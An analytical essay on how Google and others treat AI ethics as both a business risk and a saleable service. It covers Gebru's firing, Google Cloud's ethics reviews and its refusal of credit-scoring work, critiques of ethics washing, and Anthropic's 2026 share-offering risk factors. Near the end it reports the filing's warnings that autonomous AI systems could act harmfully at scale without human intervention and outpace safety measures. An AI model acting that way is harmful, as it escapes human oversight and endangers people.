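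Gebru says Google fired her, while Google maintains that she resigned. In an email to staff, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, said she had set conditions for staying and that the company would "accept and respect her decision to resign". He said the paper was shared for review only a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that it ignored research on making such models less biased and more efficient.

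Dean was right that Gebru had offered to leave, but her offer was conditional and she proposed to go later. Google made her departure immediate, so "resigned" is a generous description. His criticism of the paper also seems a weak reason to retract it, since authors can add missing references and the conference's reviewers accepted the work. Several researchers said Google had not enforced the two-week rule evenly, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

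Kahn (2020) reported that within two days, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Verdict then asked who would want Google's AI ethics services now, and suggested that customers might take their AI work to Amazon, Microsoft or IBM.

Simonite reported damage to Google's reputation among researchers. One academic turned down a $60,000 grant, a leading conference on fairness dropped Google as a sponsor, and Dean admitted to a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Simonite gave no example of a cloud customer leaving, and he did not mention the planned ethics services, which he had been the first to report nine months earlier. Nobody has shown that the scandal stopped or delayed those services.

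His feature does include a concrete example that supports Green's objection. It remained unclear who had decided to suppress the paper or why. But one employee who knew Google's review process told Simonite that research met more resistance as it got closer to search and advertising, the company's most powerful businesses. A Google source also told him that future research on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Customers considering an ethics audit by Google would have had reason to ask whether its auditors could report something the company did not want to hear.

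In February 2025 Google also rewrote its AI Principles, the rules it had been teaching, and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and some surveillance. Executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who announced the change, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. The new version still refers to human oversight, international law and human rights, but leaves Google to judge military work case by case.

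Frey had called the original principles "a living constitution" in 2020, so Google never promised that they would stay the same. But it had offered them to customers and partners as a model for more than two years. A company that copied them in 2022 would have adopted a ban on weapons that Google has since abandoned.

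## How does the reporting connect ethics as a risk with ethics as a product?

In April 2019, two months after his story on Alphabet's warning, Simonite reported in WIRED on the ethics reviews at Google Cloud. Google had already lost business because of the reviews, but Tracy Frey, who would describe the planned ethics services to him 16 months later, thought they could also bring business in. The April story links his stories on the warning and the services, since the same reviews were both an expense and a potential selling point.

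Google shut down its outside advisory council on AI that week, which was awkward for Frey's argument. According to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*, Google had appointed eight outsiders in the hope of avoiding another revolt like the one over Project Maven. One was Kay Coles James, who led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,300 people signed a letter that called her views "anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant" and demanded her removal, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google ended the council little more than a week after announcing it (not two weeks, as Biometric Update reported), saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

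The council was only advisory, so its end did not change how Google Cloud ran its reviews. But it mattered for selling the reviews, because customers cannot observe a company's internal process, and independent experts who had examined some of the cases could have told them whether to take the reviews seriously.

Simonite's April story also included criticism from Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington. That spring, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin published *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satire on AI ethics about an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into food. The imaginary designers make it fair to different demographic groups, let people contest its choices and open its workings to inspection, but it still kills people. A bias audit of the kind Google later considered likewise can show that a system treats groups alike, but not that anyone should use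 it.

### Whose losses the stories count

Simonite quoted few people in the two main stories. David Larcker was the only outside expert he quoted in the February 2019 story, and Frey and Brian Green were the only people he quoted in the August 2020 story. He didn't quote any customers or anyone harmed by an AI system in either story.

The February story focuses on what the companies stand to lose: damaged brands, weaker demand, lower revenue and legal liability. It presents Google Photos' mislabelling of Black people as an embarrassment for Google. This emphasis came partly from Simonite's source material, which was warnings written for investors.

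He had more freedom in the August story and used some of it to mention borrowers whom a lending algorithm might treat unfairly, and Black actors whom Google's celebrity software had recognised less accurately. But the only burden he put a number on was Google's 18 months of review and design. He did not estimate how many people a faulty system might affect, or how badly.

Simonite also did not say what would happen after an audit. If Google found that a bank's software was biased, readers could not tell whether the bank would have to fix it, whether Google would keep renting the bank the machines to run it, or whether the rejected applicants would find out. The audit's value to those applicants depends on the answers. He also did not mention that Google's parent company was warning investors about ethical problems with AI, although he had been the first to report it.

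### From harm to sales

A three-step business argument connects the two stories. First, an AI system harms people, the public hears about it, and trust falls. Second, distrust slows sales, because customers put off buying or choose another supplier. Third, advice that restores trust becomes worth offering, either for a fee or to help sell something else. Alphabet told investors about the first two steps in 2019, and Frey added the third.

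In her September 2020 blog post, Frey called distrust of AI "a growing barrier to adoption for enterprises". She cited the survey in which over 90 per cent of executives reported ethical issues when adopting an AI system, and 40 per cent of those abandoned the project. Taken literally, this means more than a third of all the executives had given up an AI project over ethics, which would be a large loss for a company that sells AI.

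Her footnote leads to a press release, Capgemini's *Organizations must address ethics in AI to gain public’s trust and loyalty* (2019). Capgemini is a French consulting and technology company, so it too stood to gain if businesses decided they needed help with AI. Its researchers surveyed 1,580 executives at large organisations in ten countries. The release mentions executives in "nine out of 10 organizations", and Frey may have turned this into "over 90%" of executives. The full report, *Why addressing ethical questions in AI will benefit organizations*, gives the share of executives as 86 per cent overall and below 90 per cent in every country surveyed.

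The wording of the questions matters more than those few percentage points. Capgemini showed executives more than 40 examples of ethical problems and asked whether any had "been brought to your attention" in the past two or three years. An executive could say yes after just hearing about a problem, without having encountered it while adopting a system.

The figure for abandoned projects is weaker still. Capgemini asked what the executive's organisation "did/is likely to do" when someone raised an ethical concern, and 41 per cent chose abandoning the system, though some of them may have been predicting what they would do. Respondents could evidently pick more than one answer, since 55 per cent chose slowing the system down or releasing a "watered-down" version. In its own summary, Capgemini treats all 41 per cent as having abandoned a system, and Frey took that mistake from Capgemini. She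 made another by adding "of these", which implies that the question went only to people who had met a problem. Capgemini's chart gives all 1,580 executives as its base.

The survey therefore supports only the more modest claim that most executives at large companies had heard of ethical problems with AI, and many thought such a problem could stop a project. This is still a commercial reason to offer advice on AI ethics.

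Capgemini also tested the first two steps by surveying about 4,400 consumers. Sixty-two per cent said they would trust a company more if they perceived its use of AI as ethical, and 55 per cent said they would buy more from it. Thirty-four per cent said they would stop dealing with a company if an encounter with its AI raised ethical issues. People often do not act on such intentions, particularly when changing bank or employer is difficult. Because the answers depend on what consumers perceive, a company can win their trust either by reducing harm or by making it harder to notice, and the business argument alone gives it no reason to prefer reducing harm.

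Capgemini quoted Patrick Hall of the software company H2O.ai, who told people indifferent to fairness that "you'll do financial and reputational harm to your employer if your model is discriminatory." This argument is useful for persuading a reluctant manager, but it gives the manager no reason to act on discrimination that nobody is likely to discover.

The third step needs customers who want the advice enough to pay for it, or at least to choose a supplier because of it. Frey told Simonite that customers were asking for help. But Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud, told Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, that most customers gave the risks less attention than they should. Frey and Moore can both be right, since a few worried banks could account for the requests Frey received. That would be a small market, which may help explain why Google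 ended up with a general course and no separately priced audits.

About a third of the executives in Capgemini's survey ranked pressure to introduce AI urgently among the top three causes of ethical problems, more than chose any other cause. That urgency increases a customer's need for ethics advice but also makes the customer less likely to wait for it.

### The case of lending

When Simonite gave a lending algorithm as an example of what Google might audit, Google Cloud had already decided not to build such software itself.

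Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reports that people at the company had worried about unfairness in credit scoring since 2017. In 2019, a Google Cloud committee that reviews new products considered one that would assess creditworthiness. The committee concluded that, with the technology and data then available, the product could disadvantage people by race or gender and so conflict with the company's principle on unfair bias. It reached the same conclusion when it looked again in mid-2020.

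A second committee, which reviews custom work for individual customers, faced the same problem that autumn. According to Reuters, which revealed the episode a year later, a financial firm asked Google in September 2020 to help it decide whom to lend to. Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it. But the committee voted unanimously against the project in October because the system would have to learn from past lending and could repeat past discrimination. It had turned down three similar proposals over the previous year, including ones from a credit card company and a business lender. It now stopped all custom work on creditworthiness until Google could deal with the risks.

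Google refused to build software for deciding on loans but considered auditing it. This was not hypocritical, because banks already use such software, and an outside check might help their applicants even if Google would not have built the system itself. But Google's reasons for refusing would have made the audit difficult. If its own specialists could not make a system learn safely from past loans, they could hardly assure a bank that the bank's system had done so. They could still have measured how often the software rejected applicants from different groups and suggested improvements.

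The refusals are good evidence that the reviews could stop a sale, but they don't show how much money Google gave up. The billions were a forecast for the whole market, and nobody has published the value of the rejected deals. Google also wrote that it declined "many" of the proposed credit projects in 2020, so it may have accepted some before the ban.

It is also unclear whether the refusals protected any borrowers. The financial firm could have built the system itself or gone to another supplier, and Reuters does not report what it did. Google had a selfish reason to refuse, too. American law forbids discrimination in lending, so a biased product could have led to the legal trouble that Alphabet had warned investors about. Because refusing could protect both applicants and shareholders, the decision is weak evidence of which group the committee had in mind.

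Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from Google. Reuters relied on interviews with the ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM, and Google's update is its own account of its good conduct. In it, Google writes of Timnit Gebru's disputed exit that "a prominent researcher left". The accounts also differ about who decided. Reuters describes a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, while Google describes four senior executives who must all agree. The committee may have changed in the meantime, but customers relying on its judgement would want to know whether it did.

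Google also declined work outside lending. Moore told Kahn that one customer wanted to use support-line callers' breathing and tone of voice to judge how stressed they were, and Google turned the project down because the software might be biased against some racial or ethnic groups. Google was also wary of building software to check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. It worried about the software's accuracy, and also that managers might use the same technology to obstruct a union or that a repressive government might use it to track dissidents.

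### Ethics washing

Scholars had begun to criticise this mixture of ethics and business before Google announced its services. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", the people whom technology companies make responsible for ethics. Frey had such a job. The paper argued that three beliefs common in Silicon Valley limit what ethics owners can do: that the industry's talented people are the right ones to solve its problems, that those problems have technical solutions, and that a company can do only what the market allows.

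The last belief explains much about Frey's blog post. She called careful evaluation of AI "the right thing to do" but spent more effort on showing that it was necessary for commercial success. An ethics owner who must persuade a sales department has little choice but to argue this way. The danger is that harms seem more serious when they cost a company money. Bias against people who have no lawyer, journalist or other lender is then easier to neglect than bias that might lose Google a bank's business.

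Other critics use "ethics washing" to mean ethical talk that makes a company look better than it is. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Wagner (2018) warned that companies may embrace voluntary ethics to avoid binding law. Google, Microsoft and IBM told Reuters that they would welcome clear rules, as long as they were flexible. That answer is consistent with Wagner's suspicion, because a flexible enough rule may require very little.

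The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had been on Google's short-lived council, offered a narrower definition in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019). He wrote of "ethics bluewashing", in which an organisation makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to appear more ethical than it is. Floridi did not object to profiting from ethics in itself, and he contributed a piece on turning ethical AI "into a competitive advantage" to a Capgemini collection of interviews and essays (2020).

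By his definition, the lending refusals do not look like washing. Google turned away customers and kept quiet about it for about a year, while a company seeking good publicity would have announced the decision at once. The audits are harder to judge because they brought Google attention and apparently never appeared, but Frey had said only that they might appear.

The best reply to the critics is that a company with mixed motives can still make a good decision. An applicant whom a biased system would have rejected is better off without it, whether Google acted out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, adds that critics should not dismiss ethics itself because companies misuse it. Without moral reasoning, they could not explain what is wrong with a discriminatory loan or with a company that only pretends to care about discrimination.

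This is a good defence of individual decisions but a weaker one of leaving them to companies. A commercial motive lasts only as long as the conditions that create it, and Google reserved the right to decide when credit scoring was safe enough to sell. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had held hearings on algorithmic discrimination in finance, told Reuters that companies asked to give up profits reply, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?" He favoured regulation, which would bind the competitors too. Campaigners also told Reuters that an ethics committee inside a company cannot be truly independent.

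### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, combined the warning and the sales pitch in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. A company files an S-1 with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Like a 10-K, an S-1 contains risk factors, but the 1995 safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic had more reason to be thorough than a company filing a 10-K.

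Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. Anthropic warns that people could use AI models to build deadly weapons, and that its models could improve too fast for its safety measures to keep up. It writes that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

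These dangers are far greater than anything Alphabet mentioned in 2019, but Anthropic still has to describe them as possible losses for shareholders. It warns that inadequate safety measures may lead to safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". Alphabet similarly warned that ethical challenges could hurt its revenues and operating results.

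Anthropic also uses safety to appeal to investors. On the cover, it says its legal form is consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". In a letter to prospective shareholders, its founders call it "a deeply values-driven organization", created largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Investors who believe them may expect fewer disasters and more trust from customers, the same advantage Frey claimed for Google Cloud.

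Anthropic's legal form goes further than Google's principles did. The company is a public benefit corporation, and the cover states that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people "materially affected by our conduct" and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Trustees with no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of its directors. Green's objection about the pressure to make money therefore applies less to Anthropic than to most AI companies. But Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so the people affected must rely on the directors and trustees to protect them.

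Frey's argument assumed that visible care about ethics would make a company easier to buy from. Anthropic warns investors that its position on AI safety could also bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.
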